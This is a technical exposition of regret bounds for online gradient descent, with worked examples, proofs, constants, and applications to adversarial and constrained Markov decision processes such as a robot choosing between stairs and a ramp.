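# Regret Bounds for Online Gradient Descent in Adversarial and Constrained Decision Processes

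## The repeated game, regret and decision processes

Online gradient descent is an algorithm for repeatedly making the same kind of decision when the cost of each decision is revealed only afterwards. In each round, it picks a point, sees how the cost varies around that point, and takes a short step in the direction that would have reduced the cost. Regret is the learner's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The algorithm's standard guarantee is that regret grows at most like the square root of the number of rounds, even when an opponent picks the costs.

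Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act, have borrowed this guarantee. The "point" becomes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) or a penalty for breaking a safety limit. Training then produces a long run of policies, and the theorem bounds a sum over all of them. Someone then puts one of these policies to use, so for safety the important question is what the bound on the sum implies about that one policy, which has to be worked out separately.

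### The online protocol

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, had factories and farms in mind, where a producer commits to a plan before learning what the goods will be worth. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, writes the game as a protocol that repeats for rounds $t = 1, \dots, T$:

1. The learner chooses a point $x_t$ from a convex set $K$.
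2. A convex loss function $f_t$ appears.
3. The learner pays $f_t(x_t)$.

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) opens with a guessing game that is nearly the smallest instance of the repeated game. An adversary secretly picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses $x_t$, and the learner's loss is the squared error $(x_t - y_t)^2$.

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. A function $f$ is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph lies on or above the graph:

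$$f((1-\alpha)x + \alpha y) \le (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(y) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

For a differentiable function this amounts to

$$f(y) \ge f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top (y - x) \quad \text{for all } x, y \in K,$$

so the tangent at any point lies below the whole function. That is what makes a purely local method workable, because the slope at $x$ limits how much better any distant $y$ could have been. Where $f$ has a kink and no gradient, any vector that satisfies the second inequality in the gradient's place will do, and such a vector is a subgradient. The function $|x - 0.5|$ has every slope between $-1$ and $1$ as a subgradient at its kink.

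The projection of a point onto $K$ is the nearest point of $K$. For example, projecting onto the interval from 0 to 1 turns 1.3 into 1 and leaves 0.7 unchanged. The diameter $D$ is the largest distance between two points of $K$. The constant $G$ is an upper limit on the length of the subgradients, so the losses at two points differ by at most $G$ times the distance between the points. In the guessing game, $D = 1$, and $G = 2$ because the slope of the loss is $2(x_t - y_t)$.

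Both limits have to be finite, and Hazan's reasons are simple. If losses were unbounded, the adversary could impose a very large loss in the first round and shrink the scale every round after that, so that the learner never recovered from the first loss. If the set of choices were infinite and had no structure, the adversary could assign a high loss to whatever the learner picked and always keep some untried option at zero.

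The convexity of the set matters too. Suppose there are only two options, A and B, and the learner follows a deterministic rule. An adversary who knows the rule can make only the chosen option wrong in every round, so the learner makes $T$ mistakes. "Always A" and "always B" split those $T$ mistakes between them, so the better of the two makes at most $T/2$. The learner's regret is therefore at least half a mistake per round, however long the game lasts. If the learner instead chooses a probability of playing A, the set of choices becomes a segment, the expected loss is linear along it, and the convex theory applies. Randomized policies will appear later for a similar reason.

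### Regret and its single comparator

In symbols, regret is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in K} \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x).$$

The fixed point $x$ in the second sum is the comparator. To justify comparing with one fixed point even though the losses may change every round, Orabona starts with an adversary that draws its numbers independently from one distribution. The best guess is then the mean of that distribution, and its expected loss per round is the variance. A learner who does not know the distribution can fairly be compared with that guess. Orabona next drops the assumption about where the numbers come from and keeps the formula. He grants that a single comparator is less obviously the right one when the sequence is arbitrary, but keeps it because it is simple and still useful in many settings.

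A comparator that is free to change every round, the most ambitious alternative, is too strong to be useful. Suppose the adversary flips a fair coin each round to choose 0 or 1. Any guess has an expected loss of at least $1/4$, while this comparator has zero loss. Every learner would then have an expected regret of at least $T/4$, so the measure could not separate good learners from bad ones.

Against a fixed comparator, success means regret that grows more slowly than $T$, which is what "sublinear" means. Divide such a regret by $T$ and the quotient shrinks towards zero, so that per round the learner does as well in the long run as the best fixed point. Orabona proves that a learner who always guesses the average of the past numbers has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ in the guessing game. After a thousand rounds that is about 32 in total, or 0.03 a round. After a million it is about 59,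 or 0.00006 a round. (Regret can also be negative, since the learner may move about and the comparator may not.)

Orabona traces the idea of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared an action's payoff with that of the best action for the same state of the world, and to James Hannan, who applied it to repeated games in 1957. Savage disliked the word "regret" because he thought it was emotionally charged and likely to make people assume that the loss always becomes known.

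### Low regret with high loss

Regret is the difference between two losses, so it can be small even when both are large. This happens when the learner guesses the average of past outcomes, starting at 0.5, and the adversary alternates between 0 and 1.

| Round | Number | Guess | Learner's loss | Loss of always guessing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
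| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 2.55 | 1.50 |

The best fixed guess is 0.5, so the regret after six rounds is 1.05. After a thousand rounds, the learner's total loss is about 252.4 and the comparator's is 250, a regret of 2.4. That is close to perfect as measured by regret, but the guesses have settled near 0.5, and each one misses by about half the width of the scale.

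If the adversary had played 0.3 every time, the same learner would have had a loss of 0.04 in the first round and none afterwards. Average regret is tiny in both games, but the loss is 0.25 a round in the alternating game and zero after the first round in the constant one, entirely because the best fixed guess is better in the constant game. A regret bound therefore guarantees low loss only if some member of the comparison set has low loss. Guessing the opposite of the last number would have given almost no loss in the alternating game, but regret doesn't compare the learner with that strategy because it is a rule, not a fixed point in $K$.

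### Adversaries that react

In this field, an "adversary" is whatever produces the losses, malicious or not. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. An oblivious adversary chooses the whole sequence of losses in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each loss as its round begins and may base it on what the learner has done so far.

Many regret bounds hold against both kinds of adversary. Orabona's logarithmic bound holds even if the adversary picks the number after seeing the guess. But Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) pointed out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that such a bound means something different when the adversary is adaptive. The second sum in the definition of regret evaluates the comparator on the losses that the adversary produced in response to the learner's actual play. If the learner had played the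 comparator from the start, the adversary might have produced quite different losses. An algorithm could even find an action that makes the adversary give every option an equally high loss, and repeat it forever. Its regret would stop growing, but it would be "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

Arora and colleagues prove an impossibility result using an extreme example. Suppose the learner plays some action in round one with probability $p > 0$. The adversary assigns zero loss to every action in round one. In every later round, it assigns every action a loss of 1 if the learner's first action was that one, and 0 otherwise. All actions have the same loss within any single round, so the standard regret is zero. Yet the learner's expected loss is $p$ in every round after the first, while playing any other action from the start would have given zero loss. The difference between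 the learner's loss and the loss it would have suffered by playing a fixed action from the start is called "policy regret". Since an adversary of this type exists for every learner, no algorithm can keep policy regret sublinear against all of them. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) states that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts.

The learner can achieve sublinear policy regret if the adversary's memory is limited. When losses depend only on the last $m$ actions, the learner can hold each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds, so that most of each block reflects that action alone. Arora and colleagues show that this converts regret of order $T^{1/2}$ into policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

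A first move that spoils everything after it is ordinary in robotics, though it may look contrived in a guessing game.

### Decision processes with and without constraints

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a model in which an action has a cost now and also affects where the learner finds itself next. In the version that Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, use, an episode starts in a fixed state $s_1$ and lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner, in state $s$, takes action $a$, incurs an expected loss $c_h(s,a)$, and moves to state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s' \mid s, a)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state and step a probability for every action. The value of a policy is its expected total loss over an episode:

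$$V^\pi(c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H c_h(s_h, a_h)\right].$$

Since these are losses, a low value is good. (Much of the literature counts rewards, and the sign flips.)

Suppose a robot has to cross a building. At the door it can take the stairs or the ramp. The ramp takes 5 minutes. The stairs take 2, but one time in ten the robot falls, and getting up takes another 10. The states are "at the door", "fallen" and "across". The policy "always take the stairs" has value $2 + 0.1 \times 10 = 3$ minutes and "always take the ramp" has value 5, so the stairs are better.

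A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds one or more further costs $d_i$, each with a budget $\alpha_i$ that its expected total must not exceed:

$$\min_\pi V^\pi(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi(d_i) \le \alpha_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Efroni and colleagues give the example of a car that should reach its destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars. For the robot, let the extra cost be the number of falls and the budget 0.05 per crossing. The stairs now break the constraint, with an average of 0.1 falls, while the ramp satisfies it but takes 5 minutes. A robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them does better than the ramp, averaging 4 minutes and exactly 0.05 falls. A CMDP may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, although an ordinary finite-horizon MDP always has one. The budget limits only the expected number of falls, so this robot complies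 even though it falls on average once in twenty crossings.

When episodes repeat, either model becomes the online game, where each episode is a round and the policy is the chosen point. Rosenberg and Mansour (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, study the version where losses may change arbitrarily between episodes but transition probabilities stay fixed. Regret is the total expected loss of the policies played, minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. The value of a policy is not in general convex in its action probabilities, so they choose occupancy measures (how often each state and action comes up) instead. In CMDPs, online gradient descent is usually used instead to adjust the multiplier, which weights the penalty for exceeding a budget.

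Including a state in the model solves part of the problem that Arora and colleagues raised. Within an episode, the comparator policy is evaluated on its own trajectory, so its loss does not include a fall that it would have avoided. The problem remains if the losses in one episode depend on the policies used in earlier episodes.

### The sum over training and the policy in use

A bound on a sum over training rounds does not guarantee that the policy left at the end of training is good. Suppose the robot alternates, taking the stairs in odd episodes and the ramp in even ones. Its average time is 4 minutes, the same as the best policy that respects the budget, and it averages 0.05 falls. After any even number of episodes, its regret is zero, and so is the signed violation, the sum of falls minus budget. The stairs episodes count as better than optimal because they ignore the constraint. Yet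 the stairs policy falls twice as often as the budget allows, and the ramp policy takes a minute longer than the best policy that respects the budget. If training stops on an odd episode, the final policy is the stairs policy.

Efroni and colleagues call this a cancellation of errors, and they also define a stricter sum that counts only the excess over the budget. In the robot's case, that sum reaches 25 after a thousand episodes. The difference matters in practice for physical machines. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives the example of a robot that should not be harmed while it learns to walk. A limit on the total over many episodes does not protect the robot in any single episode.

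Even when the terms of the regret cannot cancel, low regret does not guarantee a good policy in any given episode. In an MDP with no constraints, no policy can beat the best one, so every term of the regret is at least zero. Suppose the learner plays the best policy except in episodes whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it plays one that is worse by one unit. Its regret after $T$ episodes is never more than $\sqrt{T}$. After 10,000 episodes it has lost 100 units, an average of only 0.01 per episode, but it played the worse policy in episode 10,000 and will play it again at every later perfect square.

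A guarantee that rules this out has to limit the number of bad episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an algorithm uniform-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the number of episodes in which it plays a policy more than $\varepsilon$ worse than the best stays below a limit $N(\varepsilon, \delta)$ for every $\varepsilon$ at once. Such a guarantee implies a regret bound, but *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proves that even a regret bound that holds with high probability cannot be converted into a finite limit on the number of bad episodes. The survey also defines a simpler guarantee that is closer to what the user of a trained policy needs. It requires the algorithm to output, after a limited number of episodes, one policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The learner in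 the square-number example could meet that requirement if somebody chose well which of its 10,000 policies to keep.

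## The regret bound for online gradient descent

Zinkevich introduced online gradient descent for the repeated game described above. The learner starts at some point $x_1$ of $K$. After each round it steps against a subgradient $g_t$ of the loss at the point it has just played, then projects back onto $K$:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_K(x_t - \eta_t g_t).$$

Here $\Pi_K$ denotes the projection, and the positive number $\eta_t$ is the step size.

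It isn't obvious why online gradient descent should work, because each step improves the learner's position on a past loss, and the next loss may be completely different. The proof tracks the learner's distance from a fixed point $u$. If the learner does clearly worse than $u$ in a round, its next step brings it closer to $u$. Since it starts at most $D$ away, it can't keep doing clearly worse than $u$ for long.

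### The proof

Take any comparator $u$ in $K$ and keep the step size fixed at $\eta$. Orabona and Hazan both give essentially the following argument.

By convexity, the tangent at $x_t$ lies below the whole loss function, so

$$f_t(x_t) - f_t(u) \le g_t^\top (x_t - u).$$

This replaces the loss with a linear one that has the same value and slope at $x_t$. The learner makes the same move with either loss, and its regret is at least as large with the linear one. The rest of the argument therefore uses only the vectors $g_t$.

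Now follow the squared distance from the learner to $u$. Projecting a point onto a convex set never takes it further from any member of the set. (At the projected point, the directions to the original point and to $u$ form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the line from the original point to $u$ is the longest side of the triangle.) Therefore

$$\|x_{t+1} - u\|^2 \le \|x_t - \eta g_t - u\|^2 = \|x_t - u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t^\top(x_t - u) + \eta^2 \|g_t\|^2.$$

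The middle term on the right contains the linear loss difference. Solving for it gives

$$g_t^\top(x_t - u) \le \frac{\|x_t - u\|^2 - \|x_{t+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\|g_t\|^2.$$

When we add these inequalities over all rounds, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the first and last remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t) - f_t(u)\big) \le \frac{\|x_1 - u\|^2 - \|x_{T+1} - u\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \|g_t\|^2.$$

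Dropping the negative term and inserting the limits $D$ and $G$ leaves

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of travelling, because a learner with tiny steps needs many rounds to reach a good point. The second is the cost of overreacting to single losses. Orabona points out that it would disappear if the learner could see each loss before choosing. A smaller step lowers the second term and raises the first. The two are equal at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$, where each is $\tfrac12 DG\sqrt{T}$, so

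$$\text{Regret}_T \le DG\sqrt{T}.$$

Nothing in the argument depends on where the losses come from, so the bound holds even if the adversary picks $f_t$ after seeing $x_t$.

### Step sizes and constants

To use the constant step, the learner has to know $T$ in advance. Hazan's steps, $\eta_t = D/(G\sqrt{t})$, avoid this. The distances no longer cancel exactly, because each round divides them by a different step size. But since the steps only shrink, the leftover distances all have positive coefficients. Replacing each squared distance by $D^2$ then makes the coefficients themselves cancel:

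$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2\eta_T} + \frac{G^2}{2}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t.$$

With Hazan's step sizes, the first term is $\tfrac12 DG\sqrt{T}$. The second is at most $DG\sqrt{T}$ because the sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, so the total is at most $\tfrac32 DG\sqrt{T}$.

Dividing these steps by $\sqrt2$ balances the two terms and lowers the constant from 1.5 to about 1.41. *On the necessity of adaptive regularisation* (2025) gives a more general bound, which has the same constant when distances are Euclidean. Not knowing $T$ therefore raises the bound by about 41 percent. A cruder remedy is the "doubling trick", in which the learner runs the constant-step algorithm for one round, then restarts it for two rounds, four, eight and so on. Adding up the bounds for these runs gives a constant of about 3.4.

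The step sizes usually credited to Zinkevich's original paper are simply $1/\sqrt{t}$, without $D$ or $G$. Putting them into the inequality above gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{D^2}{2}\sqrt{T} + \left(\sqrt{T} - \tfrac12\right)G^2.$$

This still grows like $\sqrt{T}$, but $D$ and $G$ now enter as squares, which makes the bound much looser if they differ greatly in size. With $D = 100$ and $G = 1$ the bound is about $5{,}001\sqrt{T}$, while Hazan's step sizes give $150\sqrt{T}$.

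The bound also depends on the starting point, because the constant-step inequality contains the distance from $x_1$ to the comparator, which may be less than $D$. In a ball or an interval, a learner that starts at the centre is never more than $D/2$ from any comparator. It can then halve the constant step and get half the bound. The table applies each choice to 10,000 rounds on the interval $[-1, 1]$ with slopes of at most 1, so $D = 2$ and $G = 1$.

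| Step size | What the learner must know | Bound | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D/(2G\sqrt{T})$, from the centre | $D$, $G$, $T$ | $\tfrac12 DG\sqrt{T}$ | 100 |
| $D/(G\sqrt{T})$ | $D$, $G$, $T$ | $DG\sqrt{T}$ | 200 |
| $D/(G\sqrt{2t})$ | $D$, $G$ | $\sqrt2\, DG\sqrt{T}$ | 283 |
| $D/(G\sqrt{t})$ | $D$, $G$ | $\tfrac32 DG\sqrt{T}$ | 300 |
| $1/\sqrt{t}$ | neither $D$, $G$ nor $T$ | $\tfrac12 D^2\sqrt{T} + (\sqrt{T} - \tfrac12)G^2$ | 299.5 |

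### The failure of follow-the-leader

The learner who guessed the average of past numbers was using follow-the-leader, which always plays the point with the lowest total loss so far. That works in the guessing game because one more number hardly changes the average of many. But with linear losses on $[-1, 1]$, this point can jump from one end of the interval to the other in a single round.

Suppose the losses are $0.5x$, then $-x$, $x$, $-x$ and so on. After the first round the total is $0.5x$, so the leader is $-1$. The learner plays $-1$, and its loss under $-x$ is 1. The total is now $-0.5x$, so the leader is $+1$. The learner plays $+1$, and its loss under $x$ is also 1. If it started at 0, its total loss after 10,000 rounds is 9,999. The best fixed point has a total loss of $-0.5$, so the regret is 9,999.5. Staying at 0 throughout would have given a total loss of 0. Orabona gives the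 same example with the signs reversed.

Online gradient descent, started at 0 with steps of 0.01, moves to $-0.005$ after the first round and then alternates between $0.005$ and $-0.005$. It is also on the wrong side of 0 every time, but it loses only 0.005 a round, and its regret is about 50.5. The regret stays this low because no single loss can move the iterate by more than 0.01.

Without a correct proof, a sensible-looking method can fail like this unnoticed. Orabona gives the example of Adam, a widely used optimizer that can fail on particular sequences of losses.

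### A lower bound from coin flips

No algorithm can beat the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for general convex losses, and random losses are enough to prove this. Suppose the learner chooses $x_t$ from $[-1, 1]$ in each round and incurs loss $\varepsilon_t x_t$, where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The learner chooses $x_t$ before $\varepsilon_t is drawn, so its expected loss is always zero. The best fixed point in hindsight is the endpoint whose sign is opposite to that of $S_T = \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_T$, and its total loss is $-|S_T|$. Every learner therefore has expected regret $\mathbb{E}|S_T|$, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

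To find the size of this number, consider what one more toss does to $|S_t|$. If $S_t$ is not zero, the toss is equally likely to raise or lower $|S_t|$ by 1, so the average doesn't change. If $S_t$ is zero, $|S_t|$ rises to 1. So $\mathbb{E}|S_T|$ equals the expected number of times the running sum is at zero before the last toss, counting the start. The sum can be zero only after an even number of tosses. After $2k$ of them this has probability $\binom{2k}{k}/4^k$, which is at least $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. For even $T$,

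$$\mathbb{E}|S_T| \ge 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{T/2-1} \frac{1}{2\sqrt{k}} \ge \sqrt{T/2}.$$

For large $T$ the probability is close to $1/\sqrt{\pi k}$, and $\mathbb{E}|S_T|$ is close to $\sqrt{2T/\pi}$. After 10,000 rounds the inequality guarantees an expected regret of at least 70.7, and the actual value is about 79.8. Since this is an average over coin sequences, every learner has at least that much regret on some sequence. The adversary doesn't have to react to the learner or even know which algorithm the learner uses.

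*Optimal Strategies and Minimax Lower Bounds for Online Convex Games* (Abernethy, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) gives the argument for a cube of any dimension, with an independent coin flip for each coordinate. The expected regret is $\tfrac12 DG\,\mathbb{E}|S_T|$, which is at least $DG\sqrt{T}/(2\sqrt2)$. This lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, so online gradient descent is optimal up to a constant factor.

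### The exact value of the game

Abernethy, Bartlett and their co-authors also settle the constant in one important case. The minimax value of the game is the regret that results when the learner and the adversary both play as well as possible. For linear losses on a ball of diameter $D$ in three or more dimensions, they prove that it is exactly

$$\tfrac12 DG\sqrt{T}.$$

In each round, the adversary picks a gradient of length $G$ that is perpendicular to both the learner's current point and the sum of all earlier gradients. Such a direction always exists in three or more dimensions. The learner's loss is zero in every round because the gradient is perpendicular to its point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the sum grows by $G^2$ in each round, so after $T$ rounds the sum has length $G\sqrt{T}$. The point of the ball furthest in the opposite direction has a total loss of $-\tfrac12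 DG\sqrt{T}$.

The paper also gives a strategy for the learner whose regret never exceeds this amount. Online gradient descent started from the centre has the same guarantee, so no algorithm can guarantee less regret on such a ball, even by a constant factor.

The adversary can force less regret on an interval, which has only one dimension. The smallest regret a learner can guarantee on $[-1, 1]$ is exactly the coin-flipping figure, about 79.8 for 10,000 rounds. A learner who knows $T$ can attain it by treating the signs of all later rounds as coin flips. In each round, the learner adds these random signs to the signs of the past rounds, and plays the probability that the sum is negative minus the probability that it is positive. Either sign in the current round then leads to the same expected final regret, so the adversary cannot increase it by choosing one sign over the other.

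Online gradient descent does slightly worse than this. Suppose the losses alternate between $x$ and $-x$ for 9,900 rounds and are all $x$ for the last 100. A learner that starts at 0 with steps of 0.01 first alternates between 0 and $-0.01$, for a loss of 49.5. It then moves steadily towards $-1$, for a loss of $-49.5$. Its total loss is zero and that of the fixed point $-1$ is $-100$, so the regret is 100. The guarantee in the table is therefore tight, and the algorithm's worst-case regret is about 25 percent above the optimum on an interval.

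Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues, in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, prove that the optimal regret in online convex games equals a maximum over probability distributions for the adversary's whole sequence of moves. An adversary that draws its moves at random from the best distribution is therefore as strong as one that chooses them strategically. Finding that distribution is hard, and sharp constants remain unknown in many games. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on $\ell_p$ Balls* (2026) determines the minimax regret for linear losses on a family of sets that includes the ball and the cube, but only up to constant factors. It is still unknown how the sharp constant depends jointly on the shape of the set, its dimension, the horizon and the limits on the losses.

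There has also been progress on exact constants for the last point that gradient descent reaches, which regret bounds don't cover. *Exact Last-Iterate Bounds and Optimal Stepsizes for Proximal Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) considers gradient descent with noisy gradients on a fixed problem. In one case that it solves exactly, the best step-size schedule improves on the best constant step size by a factor that grows like $\tfrac12\sqrt{\ln T}$, which is about 1.5 at 10,000 steps. So a constant step size that is ideal for total regret may be a poor choice when only the final point will be used.

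### Removing the assumptions

The theorem assumes convex losses with a known bound on their gradients, access to those gradients, a bounded set that is easy to project onto, and a fixed comparator. Some of these assumptions are much easier to drop than others.

With a constant step size, the proof still works when the set is unbounded ($D$ is infinite), because it uses only the distance from $x_1$ to the comparator. The bound then depends on the comparator. With a step size of 0.01, $G = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 100 for a comparator at distance 1, 5,050 at distance 10, and 500,050 at distance 100. A learner who knew that the relevant distance was 10 could choose a larger step size and lower the bound from 5,050 to 1,000.

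On an unbounded set, no algorithm can have a finite regret bound that holds for all comparators. If the coin flips above don't sum to zero, a fixed point far enough out beats the learner by any amount we like. Orabona warns that online gradient descent with decreasing steps can fail on such sets. He recommends "parameter-free" algorithms, which come close to the best bound for every comparator without knowing how far away it is. McMahan and Abernethy, in *Minimax Optimal Algorithms for Unconstrained Linear Optimization*, replace the best point of a bounded set with a benchmark function chosen beforehand, and analyse the optimal play for a broad range of such functions.

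**An unknown slope limit.** If the learner's guess for $G$ is ten times too high or too low, the constant-step bound becomes about five times larger. It can avoid guessing by using the gradients it has already seen:

$$\eta_t = \frac{D}{\sqrt{2\sum_{s=1}^t \|g_s\|^2}} \quad\text{gives}\quad \text{Regret}_T \le D\sqrt{2\sum_{t=1}^T \|g_t\|^2}.$$

This bound is at most $\sqrt2\,DG\sqrt{T}$, the same as when $T$ is unknown, and it is much smaller if most of the gradients are short. Of all the assumptions, this is probably the one whose removal weakens the bound least.

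On some sets, such as those used in matrix completion, projection (finding the nearest allowed point) is the slowest part of online gradient descent. The online Frank–Wolfe method avoids projection by minimizing a linear function over the set, which is often much faster, and moving part of the way towards the minimizer. Its regret grows like $T^{3/4}$.

Weibel, Gaillard and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Projection-Free Algorithms for Online Learning*, express the search for the worst possible losses as a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that computers can solve reliably. Solving it gives the exact worst-case regret for a chosen algorithm and horizon. Guided by the solutions, they prove a bound of $1.74\,DG\,T^{3/4}$, where the best earlier constant was 8. In the 10,000-round example, the new bound is still 3,480, compared with 200 for ordinary online gradient descent.

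Their calculations, for up to 100 rounds, suggested that no tuning of the method would improve the $T^{3/4}$ rate. *An $\Omega(T^{3/4})$ lower bound for projection-free online learning with linear minimization oracles* (2026) has since given a lower bound of that order. It also shows that with $m$ linear minimizations per round, suitable steps give a regret of at most $4.8\,DG\max\{T^{3/4}m^{-1/4}, \sqrt{T}\}$, so the $\sqrt{T}$ rate returns once $m$ reaches $T$.

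**Loss values without gradients.** In many problems the learner finds out what its choice cost but not what nearby choices would have cost. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2004), in *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, adapt gradient descent to this case. The idea is easiest to see in one dimension. The learner tosses a coin $s = \pm1$, plays $x + \delta s$ instead of $x$, and uses

$$\hat g = \frac{s\, f(x + \delta s)}{\delta}$$

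as if it were the gradient. Averaged over the coin, this is $\big(f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta)\big)/(2\delta)$, the slope of the loss across a short interval around $x$. A single observed value therefore gives the right slope on average.

The estimates are very noisy, however. If losses lie between $-1$ and 1, an estimate can be as large as $1/\delta$, which replaces $G$ in the regret bound. On $[-1,1]$, starting from the centre, that gives $\sqrt{T}/\delta$. The learner also has to stay $\delta$ away from the ends, which adds at most $\delta T$ to the regret. For linear losses fixed in advance, choosing $\delta = T^{-1/4}$ makes the total $2T^{3/4}$, or 2,000 after 10,000 rounds instead of 100. Other convex losses add an error of order $\delta$ per round, which changes the constant but not the rate. The slower rate is specific to this simple method, and Hazan's textbook also describes a near-optimal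 algorithm for linear losses.

**A moving comparator.** Suppose the comparator is a sequence $u_1, \dots, u_T$. The distances in the proof cancel as before, except that the target shifts between rounds. A shift from $u_t$ to $u_{t+1}$ adds at most $2D\|u_{t+1} - u_t\|$ to the squared distance. If $P$ is the total length of the comparator's path, the bound becomes

$$\frac{D^2 + 2DP}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2},$$

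and the best constant step gives $G\sqrt{T(D^2 + 2DP)}$.

On $[-1, 1]$, each jump from one end to the other adds at most 4 to the squared distance. If the learner starts at the centre and makes its steps five times larger, a comparator that jumps six times in 10,000 rounds raises the regret bound from 100 to 500. If the comparator jumps in a fixed fraction of all rounds, the bound grows linearly in $T$ and is no longer useful.

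The comparator can also depend on the points the learner plays. *Exact-Form Regret for Gradient Descent, Mirror Descent and Follow-the-Regularized-Leader* (2026) defines regret as how much lower the learner's total loss would have been if it had replaced every point $x$ it played with $\phi(x)$, for a fixed rule $\phi$. Ordinary regret is the case in which $\phi$ sends every point to the same $u$. The paper covers all rules for which the displacement $x - \phi(x)$ is the gradient of a smooth function $\Psi$. Online gradient descent with a constant step has regret of at most $G\sqrt{6LBT}$ against all of these rules simultaneously, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of $\Psi$ changes and $B$ bounds how much $\Psi$ varies over the set. The unmodified algorithm therefore has a stronger guarantee than the one usually proved for it, although the guarantee covers only rules of this kind.

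**Non-convex losses.** The proof uses convexity only in its first line, to bound a difference between losses by a difference between linear functions. The rest holds for any vectors, and *A regret minimization approach to fixed-point iterations* (2025) states the inequality in that form, without mentioning losses. Online gradient descent therefore still has low regret on the linear approximations of a non-convex loss. But these approximations no longer always lie below the loss, so low regret on them may tell us nothing about regret on the original losses.

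For example, suppose every loss is $-x^2$ on $[-1, 1]$ and the learner starts at 0. The slope there is zero, so the learner never moves. Its regret on the linear approximations is zero, but either end of the interval would have been better by 1 in every round, so its true regret after 10,000 rounds is 10,000. A small perturbation would send the learner toward one end in this case, but not if the loss had a shallow local minimum at 0 and lower values near the ends. This failure is the most serious of the six for modern reinforcement learning, because the loss of a neural-network policy is generally not convex in the network's weights.

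### Logarithmic regret from curved losses

So far the worst losses have been linear. If every loss curves upwards by a minimum amount, the learner can do much better. A function is $\alpha$-strongly convex if it lies above its tangent by at least $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the squared distance:

$$f(u) \ge f(x) + g^\top(u - x) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\|u - x\|^2.$$

The extra term improves the first line of the proof, because the learner's excess loss is now smaller than the linear approximation by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|x_t - u\|^2$. With steps of $1/(\alpha t)$, the coefficient left over on each squared distance is

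$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\eta_t} - \frac{1}{\eta_{t-1}} - \alpha\right) = \frac{1}{2}\big(\alpha t - \alpha(t-1) - \alpha\big) = 0.$$

The travelling cost has gone completely. Only the cost of overreacting is left, and since the steps now shrink like $1/t$, Hazan obtains

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{G^2}{2\alpha}(1 + \ln T).$$

In the guessing game the loss $(x - y_t)^2$ has $\alpha = 2$ and $G = 2$, so the bound is $1 + \ln T$, or about 10.2 after 10,000 rounds. The constant step $D/(G\sqrt{T})$ guarantees only 200. The update also turns into something familiar. With a step of $1/(2t)$ and a gradient of $2(x_t - y_t)$, the new guess is

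$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \frac{x_t - y_t}{t},$$

which is exactly the average of the first $t$ numbers. Online gradient descent with these steps and follow-the-leader are the same algorithm here, and the new bound is a quarter of the $4 + 4\ln T$ given earlier.

Abernethy, Bartlett and their co-authors show that follow-the-leader is optimal when the adversary must play quadratic losses with curvature $\alpha$. The exact value of that game is $\frac{G^2}{2\alpha}\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T\right)$, provided the learner must stay within a certain distance of the leader. The restriction is needed because the paper limits the slope only at the point the learner plays. On a large enough set, an unrestricted learner could alternate between two distant points, and the curvature would give every fixed comparator such a large loss that the regret became negative.

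Smoothness, which limits how sharply a loss can bend, doesn't give the same improvement. Linear losses are as smooth as possible, yet they force regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. The losses in decision processes are often linear. The expected loss of a policy is linear in its occupancy measure, and the penalty for exceeding a budget is linear in the multiplier, so neither has the curvature that logarithmic regret requires.

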